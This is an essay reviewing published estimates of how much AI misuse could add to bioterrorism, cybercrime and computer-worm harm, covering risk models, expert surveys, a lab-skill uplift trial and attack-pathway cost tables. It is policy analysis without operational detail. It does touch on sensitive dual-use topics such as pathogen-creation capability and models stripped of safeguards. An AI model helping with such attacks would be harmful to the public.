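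Righetti keeps O the same in the AI scenario, even though one of the two conditions concerns planning. This is because the average person who gets through the laboratory stage with AI help will, in Righetti's view, be less capable than the few who get through without it, which roughly cancels AI's help with planning.

### The headline and the 2 million deaths behind it

GovAI's summary page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives somewhat different figures from the full report. It says the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion a year. In the full report, Righetti estimates that the probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.05% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase worth about $100 billion at $8.75 million per death. The summary page's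 probabilities match the median answers of 11 reviewers, who put expected deaths at 2,000 and 8,000.

Either version would be in the same range as the $100 billion a year that a 20% increase in cybercrime would cost. But the pandemic estimates consist almost entirely of the dollar value assigned to lives lost, and the full report's figure leaves out illness and economic disruption, which can be enormous in a pandemic.

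If an extra 0.5 percentage points of annual probability adds an expected 10,000 deaths a year, the average epidemic would kill 2 million people. On these numbers, AI would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century from about 10% to 45%. The next table shows how expected deaths per year change when the added probability or the deaths per epidemic is ten times smaller or larger.

| Rise in yearly probability | 200,000 deaths per epidemic | 2 million deaths | 20 million deaths |
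|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percentage points | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At $12 million per death, the value GovAI's headline figure implies, the estimates in the table range from about $1 billion to $12 trillion a year. The extremes are unlikely because the yearly probability and the death toll would both have to be wrong in the same direction, but a tenfold error in one of them is plausible. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly probability with AI is 0.15% to about 13%. The log-normal curve fitted to 72 historical epidemics in the previous section has a mean of about 25 million deaths, but an attack with a virus that health services contained fairly quickly might cause 200,000 or fewer.

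Righetti reports the median of many model runs with different inputs, but expected harm is a mean. This probably explains why multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths rather than the 2,000 in the report. The mean is much higher than the median when results are this skewed. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. If the results are log-normal with that spread, the mean is about four times the median, so expected deaths would be nearly 60,000 a year with AI rather than 14,000, and about 8,000 without AI rather than 2,000. The added harm would then be about 50,000 deaths a year. The log-normal is an approximation, but the headline figure understates expected harm under any similarly skewed distribution.

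The report's second AI scenario adds help with identifying dangerous viruses. Righetti raises D from 2.5 million to 10 million and E from 20% to 30%, and median deaths rise to 52,000 a year. The probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, so nearly all of the extra harm comes from more severe epidemics.

### Reviewers and forecasters

Righetti's 11 reviewers were six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but individuals disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. They had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and numbers before they answered, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates independently.

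In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

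In both studies, AI therefore multiplies the risk by roughly five to seven, but they count different epidemics. Righetti counts only those that lone attackers cause and that kill more than 10,000 people, while the survey counts those from any human cause that kill more than 100,000. The survey also isn't an independent check on Righetti's estimate, since Righetti used its answers as evidence for several of the six factors.

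Expected deaths can be roughly calculated from the survey's answers, although it had no question about them. An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual probability, with at least 100,000 deaths per pandemic, adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If the average were 2 million deaths, it would add 24,000.

Most experts in the survey thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast would mean that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%. It seems more likely that many experts imagined that an AI able to pass the test would also be more capable in general.

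### Open-weight models

Anyone can download a model with published weights and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open release of AI systems that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This estimate is relative to a world where nobody releases such models openly and closed models have high-quality safeguards. The post does not conclude that open weights are harmful overall, because it gives greater importance to the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which it argues open models can reduce by helping safety research and raising public awareness.

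One reply compared the 100,000 figure with deaths from natural epidemics. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year, equivalent to about 2.4 million people today. The estimate therefore amounts to a 4% increase in epidemic deaths. The commenter had little idea whether 4% was too high or too low, and the record of natural epidemics isn't enough to tell. When asked whether such figures came from a model, the post's author said expert surveys had produced more formal estimates that were not yet public.

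At 2 million deaths per epidemic, an expected 100,000 deaths a year would require the annual probability of an epidemic to rise by 5 percentage points, ten times GovAI's headline estimate. The mean of Righetti's results may be about four times the median, which would explain much of the difference.

The institute's survey offers another check on the figure. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with closed weights, protection against jailbreaking, and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. At 2 million deaths per epidemic, the difference is 17,000 expected deaths a year. Some of that reduction comes from screening DNA orders, which would help whether or not weights were open. For the difference to reach 100,000 deaths a year, the average epidemic would have to kill about 12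 million people.

### Motive, means and laboratory skill

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that people with the skill to make a biological weapon seldom want one. As evidence, it cites the nearly 10,000 PhDs the United States awards in the biological and biomedical sciences each year and the five deaths in the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001. Intent is not enough either. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and a clear intention to kill, but it failed to make biological weapons and turned to the nerve agent sarin.

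Righetti's model already reflects this doubt in its tiny value for R, but it can't show whether R would stay tiny if making a virus became easier. AI could raise R by far more than a factor of two if the difficulty currently deters people with a motive, but R might not change at all if most of them would prefer guns or explosives anyway. Fewer than two dozen biological attacks have ever taken place, according to an expert quoted by Transformer, so the record can't show whether a lack of knowledge stops people.

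Another doubt is whether an AI system can teach laboratory skills through text. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and rarely write down. Sceptics say that reading instructions can't replace months at the bench. However, o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to test hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests that experts may call such knowledge tacit only because no one person can hold all the scattered details without years of experience. Even so, a model that can diagnose a failed experiment may be of little use to someone who can't carry out the experiment.

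In a randomised trial for the non-profit Active Site, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. They gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some of them without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group (five people). The difference was not statistically significant, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

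With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Righetti's condition, a gain of 10 points, is just outside that range. The trial's tasks and time limit differed from those in the condition, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that mid-2025 models did not meet the condition.

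Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. So experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test about laboratory work and overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Both errors make sense if hands-on skill is a separate barrier from knowledge.

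When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. This implies a much weaker link between skill and risk than Righetti's, where a gain of 10 percentage points multiplies the risk by seven. One reason is that Parry and colleagues count accidental releases, which would be part of the baseline and might not change much with better-trained novices.

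The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have been published, so the only randomised evidence on novices comes from models that are more than a year old. Models have improved greatly since then, so the null result is less reassuring than it was.

AI may also help skilled people more than novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than novices, and it reports that in recent company tests, models sped up experts' research but tended to confuse novices. If AI doubled the laboratory success of PhDs and helped nobody else, Righetti's probability would rise from 0.15% to 0.27%. That is much smaller than the headline increase, but it requires only 150,000 people to improve at something close to their own field.

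### Too little evidence for a numerical floor

One can accept an estimate like Righetti's as a guide but reject it as the basis for a rule. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds that outside auditors could check across AI companies. They estimate the expected harm that AI adds and multiply it by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and may be more than 1 for open weights.

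For cyberattacks, they made an illustrative calculation from public data. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a quantitative lower bound, and used the method only to identify what evidence is missing. The six factors show why. More trials could narrow the estimate of laboratory success, and tests of DNA screening could improve the estimate for the obstacles outside the laboratory, but neither would show how many people would try. Righetti expects that number to be the hardest to estimate, and thinks government agencies with private information may be better placed to do it.

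## How much harm is expected from AI-assisted cybercrime and fraud?

Cybercrime is much easier to count than attempts to start an epidemic, because millions of people fall victim to it every year. Even so, published estimates of its yearly cost range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Most victims never report their losses, researchers disagree about which crimes and costs to include, and security companies gain publicity from high estimates.

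To find a baseline that AI companies and governments could use, Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates. They took seven directly from the original sources and calculated the other 20 from surveys, complaint records, cryptocurrency payments and similar data. Some of the largest totals, including three that the research organisation RAND published in 2018, do not estimate expected yearly harm. The RAND figures range from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion, and the highest is more than a fifth of world output. Two of them leave out the probability of attack, so they give the loss if every exposed asset were attacked successfully. One of those two treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third uses about 900 incidents that were serious enough to enter a commercial database and assumes that every company in the same sector loses a similar share of its revenue.

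### Three sources for one baseline

Lukosiute and colleagues combined three sources to reach a figure of about $500 billion a year, because no single source covers individuals, businesses and spending on defence.

For individuals, they start from the 2020 survey's figure of about $49 lost per American adult per year to six kinds of cybercrime. They multiply this by 1.25 for inflation and divide by 30%, because the six kinds made up about that share of cybercrime against individuals. They then multiply by 267 million American adults, and by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world's. The result is about $207 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

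The 30% figure is doubtful. Lukosiute and colleagues also report that the six kinds covered only 14% of cybercrime by 2024, after cryptocurrency investment scams had grown quickly. They list 14% among their inputs but calculate with 30%. They explain that they weight by the number of crimes, and concede that weighting by dollars may be more correct. At 14%, individual losses would be about $440 billion and the whole baseline about $740 billion.

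For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues use a 2025 British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% of firms had identified a breach or attack, 16% of those had suffered harm, and the worst incident cost each harmed firm £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures gives about $726 per firm. They then multiply by 3 to allow for incidents other than the worst one, by the 1.4 million British businesses with employees, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to reach the world economy. The product is about $175 billion, which they report as $200 billion.

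The multiplier of 3 is their own judgement, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Firms that identified attacks had about 20 a year on average. The world total for businesses would be about $60 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, and about $1.2 trillion if every attack cost as much as the worst. They chose a number near the bottom because losses are skewed, so the worst incident probably accounts for much of the damage. But the skew also makes the £8,260 average unreliable. The survey has cost data from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, and some firms in that size range have over 100,000. The average could change a great deal depending on whether the sample included one of these very large firms.

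The remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. Market research firms estimate that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on cybersecurity in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a midpoint and assume that half of it pays for responding to incidents. They leave that half out because the business figure already includes it.

The total covers fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud, which is how many victims of a breach lose money. It omits lost trust in online services, as well as stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are hard to price. It also omits harm that isn't financial, such as victims' distress, deaths when an attack disrupts a hospital, and the suffering of people whom gangs force to work in scam compounds. Lukosiute and colleagues think the omitted harms may well exceed the ones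 they counted.

Their 90% interval, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, is a judgement about all these uncertainties rather than a statistical calculation. The $440 billion figure for individuals and the multiplier of 3 for businesses both suggest that harm near the top of the interval is more likely than harm near the bottom.

### Why the FBI's total is thirty times lower

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. The FBI doesn't intend this figure as an estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, though news stories often cite it as the cost. About 85% of the complaints came from American addresses. The figure includes only money that victims lost directly, so it leaves out most of the cost of repairs and all spending on defence. It also includes only reported losses, and in 2016 the head of the centre estimated that only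 10% to 12% of American victims reported theirs.

Lukosiute and colleagues multiply the FBI's $16.6 billion by 3.8 to include the rest of the world and by 10 to include unreported crime. This gives $631 billion, more than their own baseline. The tenfold correction is probably too large, since people who lose more are more likely to report it. If victims reported 90% of losses, which Lukosiute and colleagues consider extreme, the total would be about $70 billion. The FBI data are therefore consistent with almost any baseline within the researchers' interval and do little to narrow it.

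AI uplift that increased losses by 20% would add $3.3 billion to the FBI's total of $16.6 billion, but $100 billion to the corrected total. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound and warn that a threshold based on reported losses would greatly understate the harm.

### What 20%, 2% and 0.2% mean

Since a 20% rise on the $500 billion baseline adds $100 billion a year, a 2% rise adds $10 billion and a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose these amounts because AI companies have used $100 billion as a mark of catastrophic harm, and one company and California's SB 53 use $1 billion. The percentages depend on the baseline:

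| Added harm per year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that every part of the baseline grows at the same rate. If AI increased losses and repair costs but not defence spending, only $400 billion of the baseline would grow, and that portion would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. Companies that feared AI-assisted attacks might also spend more on defence before losses rose, which would count as added harm even if crime did not increase.

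Yearly harm could rise by 20% without a new kind of attack. It equals the number of criminals, times the attacks each of them attempts, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage when it does. If AI raised each of these four factors by only 5%, yearly harm would rise by about 22%. Lukosiute and colleagues also say that more efficient versions of existing attacks could be enough, but they leave it to other researchers to estimate how much AI has raised any of the factors.

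### Estimating uplift one attack at a time

The most developed method for doing so comes from the non-profit SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors above, and break the chance of success into the stages that an attacker must complete.
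3. Estimate every factor for a world where criminals get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI ability, such as scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI systems reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from each expert's range many thousands of times and records the resulting totals.

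The result is a distribution of yearly damage, which allows statements such as "there is an X% chance that AI adds more than $Y a year". The success probabilities of the stages multiply, so small improvements at each stage compound. An attack with six stages that each work 70% of the time succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 75%, the attack succeeds about 18% of the time. The overall success rate can still stay low if one stage is very unlikely to succeed and AI doesn't help with it.

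*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and include data theft, denial of service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of infrastructure. To estimate the risk without AI, the paper uses police and industry data, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI.

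They measure AI ability with two tests. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, which they rank by how quickly the fastest human team solved each one. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each factor, experts consider a task from one of the tests and estimate the factor's value if criminals had an AI system that could solve the task. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their reasons in a workshop and answer again.

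Collecting estimates from experts is slow. For the scenario of ransomware against small companies, each expert had to give 50 estimates, and only nine of the 43 experts Murray and colleagues approached took part. The researchers therefore used expert estimates only for that scenario. For the other eight, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

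On the ransomware scenario, where the language model could be compared with human experts, its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the factors multiply, the experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times the model's. If the experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. But the experts may also be wrong. One of them gave an estimate for a world with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently by overlooking the baseline, and the experts disagreed most about quantities, which have no natural upper limit.

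In the models, AI systems available in late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and systems able to solve every task in both tests would raise it much further. AI adds attackers in some scenarios and makes attacks more successful or more damaging in others. It doesn't consistently help unskilled criminals more than skilled ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates also assume that criminals have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, so they measure what AI could add to the harm if safeguards failed.

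The largest gap for estimating aggregate harm is that neither test measures the ability to deceive people. Much of the baseline is fraud, where criminals need to persuade victims and rarely need to break into anything. In the phishing scenario, the researchers have to assume that a system's score on hacking tasks is related to how well it writes a fake message from the boss, which they acknowledge is a limitation. The tests also become outdated quickly. In late 2025 the best system solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that the risk models use, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because scores had reached about 93%.

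### A total for one AI system

Anterola and colleagues use a simpler model that covers all of cybercrime. For each type of attack, which they call a pathway, the yearly harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average loss when it does. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the products with and without AI, summed over all pathways:

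Added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

They divide the $500 billion baseline among ten pathways, then estimate the effect of public access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more, or 16 million, with it. They also assume that 12% of the added attempts succeed and that each success costs $10,000, so the added harm is $19.2 billion. The table gives the same calculation for every pathway.

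| Pathway | Attempts per year without AI | Loss per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | $10,000 | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | $20,000 | 15% | 10% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | 15% | 17% | 20% | $15 billion |
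| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | $550,000 | 10% | 20% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | $4 million | 10% | 50% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | $4 million | 10% | 50% | 60% | $6 billion |
| Previously unknown flaws | 2,500 | $50 million | 5% | 20% | 1% | $0.06 billion |
| Software suppliers | 700 | $500 million | 5% | 10% | 1% | $0.18 billion |
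| Critical infrastructure | 60 | $3 billion | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | $10 billion | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | under $0.01 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion a year, or about 13.6% of the baseline. Attacks that need little skill and happen in large numbers (the first four rows) make up $49.65 billion, or 73%, of the total. Success rates fall in the last four rows because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would draw less-skilled people into attacks on hard targets, where nearly all of them would fail.

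### Measurements and guesses

Only two of the important inputs, the $500 billion baseline and the 60% success rate against large firms, come from outside the paper. The success rate comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining numbers and describe them as illustrative. They set the number of attempts, success rates and losses for the ten pathways so that the existing harm would add up to $500 billion. They therefore say that the dominance of low-skill attacks is a modelling choice and not a finding.

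The one measured ability has a limited effect on the total. The model attributes $18 billion to the two pathways that use the 60% success rate. The total is $55.9 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and $49.9 billion for a system that never completed it. Most of the harm comes from assumptions about phishing, fraud and simple malware, which the test doesn't measure. The 60% is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they instead multiply estimated success rates for each stage of such an attack, which would lower the total to about $52 billion.

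Some of the baseline numbers look wrong. At a 10% success rate, sixty attempts a year on critical infrastructure would mean six successful attacks, each costing $3 billion. The last row has slightly more than one $10 billion attack a year, but $10 billion is a high estimate for WannaCry, one of the most damaging attacks on record. These rows contribute almost nothing to the added harm, but if $30 billion of the baseline belongs in other rows, the added harm in those rows would be larger.

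A more important assumption is that AI only adds attempts and doesn't help existing criminals. The formula allows for both, but the calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals used the same AI systems and achieved the same success rates in the first six rows, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion, and the added harm across all pathways would be about $164 billion, or a third of the baseline. It is hard to see why only newcomers would use AI, so the $67.9 billion estimate seems too low on the model's own assumptions.

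The total is also proportional to the baseline. Anterola and colleagues get $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, and $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion. Their only firm conclusion about the size of the harm is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year, whichever baseline is right.

### Gross and net harm

The $67.9 billion is the gross harm from attackers' use of AI. Net harm is that figure minus the harm AI prevents by helping defenders. The same abilities that help criminals find a software flaw help companies find and fix it first, and email providers can use AI to filter phishing messages from billions of accounts.

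Anterola and colleagues test how much this could matter by assuming that defenders cancel part of the added harm from the first four pathways, where they think AI-assisted defence is most mature:

| Share of added low-skill harm that defence cancels | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

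The percentages aren't based on any measurement of how well AI-assisted defence works, so they show only how sensitive the total is to it. Net harm could be lower than the bottom row, or even negative, because defenders could also use AI to prevent crimes that would have happened without it. The first four pathways already cost $260 billion a year. If AI-assisted defence reduced that by about 19%, it would cancel all of the added low-skill harm, and a 13.6% reduction across all cybercrime would cancel the whole $67.9 billion.

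Whether this happens depends partly on who has the better defences. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that large companies and rich countries account for most spending on cybersecurity, while small businesses, hospitals, local governments and poorer countries may benefit much less from AI. Criminals can also move to the victims who are easiest to attack. Total losses worldwide could therefore fall while losses rise for the people least able to afford them. A defence that takes two years to spread also doesn't protect the people robbed in the meantime.

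### A yearly total and a single incident

As with the frauds of Risk A, the $67.9 billion is a yearly total and can't be compared with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, which applies to a single incident. The average loss in the pathways that produce 73% of the harm is between $10,000 and $550,000. Anterola and colleagues say they use $1 billion only as a rough yardstick for yearly harm.

The same model can be used to estimate how often AI would cause an incident above $1 billion. Only the last two pathways have an average loss that high. AI adds 1.2 attempts a year on critical infrastructure, of which 0.2% succeed, and 0.24 attempts a year at a national-scale compromise, of which 0.1% succeed. Together these add about one success every 380 years. Under the same assumptions, AI adds $67.9 billion of harm every year but almost no risk of an incident that would count under the law.

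The 380 years shouldn't be taken literally, because the model gives every attack in a pathway the same loss. Real losses vary widely, and some attacks on software suppliers, which cost $500 million on average, would exceed $1 billion. In the model, AI adds about one successful attack on a software supplier every three years, so the real frequency of incidents above $1 billion could be many times higher. The guesses about elite attackers also affect this estimate much more than they affect the yearly total.

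The two figures also measure different costs. The $500 billion baseline includes companies' defence spending, which no incident directly causes, while the SB 53 figure covers property damage.

### Why crime statistics would miss a small rise

A 2% rise in cybercrime would cost $10 billion a year but would be too small to detect in the statistics. In the British survey, about 150 of the 2,180 firms had suffered a harmful breach. With a sample that small, the number of affected firms would vary by chance from year to year, and a rise would have to be about 22% to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. To detect a 2% rise, the government would have to survey about 260,000 firms each year. These calculations cover only the number of victims. The average loss varies even more, because a few very large losses dominate it.

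Larger samples would not remove every problem. The head of the FBI's centre could only put the share of American victims who complained to the FBI at 10% to 12%, and a rise from 10% to 12% would increase reported losses by 20% with no increase in crime. Criminals also change methods, so the surveys cover a shrinking part of the problem, as the drop from 30% to 14% shows. Even a clear rise wouldn't reveal its cause, because cybercrime was growing before criminals had AI systems and nobody can observe the same year without them.

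Models of uplift have a related weakness. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are valuable because people can check them later, and give the example of a predicted tenfold rise in damages, which should be visible in the yearly figures if it happened. A prediction of 2%, or even 13.6%, is too small to check this way.

Lukosiute and colleagues therefore propose looking for signs that criminals are using AI and that it is working. Analysts could check malware samples for code written by AI and follow what criminals say about AI tools on their forums. Researchers could regularly test AI systems on a set of typical attacks. Lukosiute and colleagues also suggest tracking how many people work in fraud. The United Nations estimates that gangs in Myanmar may be forcing about 120,000 people to carry out online scams, and gangs in Cambodia another 100,000. If AI systems could run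 scams better and more cheaply than these workers, gangs might need fewer people.

These signs are better evidence of the spread of AI than of the harm. Criminals might use AI to write the same malware with less effort and do no more damage. The employment figures could rise or fall, since gangs might want more workers if AI made each one more profitable. AI-written code may also become hard to recognise, or so common in ordinary software that we would learn little from finding it in malware.

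To turn the signs into an estimate, Lukosiute and colleagues suggest choosing attacks that represent the main kinds of cybercrime, weighted by the damage each does. A permanent panel of security specialists, researchers and economists would then periodically review the evidence and judge whether AI had raised the harm past some limit, such as 20% for one type of crime. This seems more practical than waiting for the totals to change, but the panel would face the same difficulty as the nine experts on ransomware, who disagreed most about the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Better data on those two quantities would help more than further tests of AI systems. Anterola and colleagues hope that the incident reports required by SB 53 and the EU's AI Act will supply some of this data, but reports of serious incidents alone would leave out the small frauds that make up most of the total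 they estimate.

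## Could a cyberattack be a single catastrophe too?

In Anterola and colleagues' model, public access to a very capable AI system adds about one incident above $1 billion every 380 years. But two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, probably cost at least $1 billion each, without help from AI. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine separately. One release can harm hundreds of thousands of victims, and their combined losses count as harm from a single event.

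### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

The WannaCry and NotPetya worms both used hacking tools from the US National Security Agency that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it spread to companies in other countries.

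In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report published in July 2026, Halstead and Righetti searched for estimates of the damage from NotPetya and found only one academic study that explained its method. In that study, Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion of losses at eight firms outside Ukraine. They then compared those firms' customers and suppliers with similar unaffected companies and found another $7.3 billion of lost revenue. The total is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. It may be too high, because rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales. It may also be too low, because it omits governments and Ukrainian companies, and about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine.

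A second method gives only $2.6 billion. It starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, then adjusts the cost per computer for income in each affected country. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti estimate $3 billion to $10 billion and trust the upper end more.

They estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in losses. They get the upper figure by assuming that each infected computer cost as much as under NotPetya, and the lower one by scaling up the losses of English hospitals. But in a footnote they scale up two published estimates for England's health service in a different way and get $4.4 billion and $68 billion. This method probably exaggerates, because the health service was one of the best-known victims, but I still wouldn't put much weight on the upper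 limit of $4 billion.

NotPetya, which may be the most expensive cyberattack ever, cost $10 billion, about as much as one week of ordinary cybercrime on the baseline of $500 billion a year. Among the other large attacks that the US cybersecurity agency CISA reviewed in 2020, the most expensive was a theft of government personnel records that cost $760 million. Halstead and Righetti count two worms that each cost more than $1 billion between 2009 and 2025, which gives a yearly probability of about 13% and an expected loss of around $1 billion a year, or 0.2% of the baseline.

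### How much worse they could have been

So far, nearly all cyber harm has accumulated from smaller crimes. But two events are very little evidence about a risk with a fat tail, and both worms did less damage than they might have. WannaCry contained a kill switch, apparently by mistake, which a security researcher triggered after seven hours. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Fixes for the flaw that both worms used had also been available for one to two months.

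Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage without these limits in several ways. The number of computers infected by WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours. If that had continued and damage had grown in proportion, two more hours would have brought the total to $6 billion, eight more hours to $210 billion and thirteen to $3.9 trillion. By then the worm would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers. They reject the highest figures, because a worm slows down as it runs out of targets and defenders disconnect their systems. Damage also wouldn't keep growing in proportion to infections, because a company that has closed after 10% of its computers failed loses little more when the rest fail.

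Applying NotPetya's supposed 0.5% loss of GDP to the whole world gives $408 billion. A third method assumes that a worm destroys 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each. Halstead and Righetti report $25 billion, but 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. Neither figure includes business lost while computers are down.

The fourth estimate comes from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, which in 2019 published three versions of a scenario about a hypothetical ransomware worm called Bashe. In the mildest version, the worm encrypts about 30 million computers.

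| Bashe scenario | Mildest | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Lost production and consumption | $50 billion | $93 billion | $112 billion |
| Clean-up | $8 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| Ransoms | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Indirect losses through trade | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

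Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 could have cost around $100 billion. Security has improved since then, so they treat about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today. That is less than ordinary cybercrime costs in four months.

In the mildest Bashe scenario, the attackers collect $1 billion and cause $85 billion of harm, whereas in a typical fraud the criminal gains much of what the victim loses. Halstead and Righetti doubt that a criminal gang would choose a worm, because targeted attacks would make money more reliably. A worm is more likely to come from a state or from someone who wants to cause destruction for its own sake.

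### The GovAI model of AI-enabled worms

More such people used to have the necessary skill. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then made this too difficult for most of them, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would release a damaging worm if they could. This is an important difference from biology, where few people seem to want to start an epidemic.

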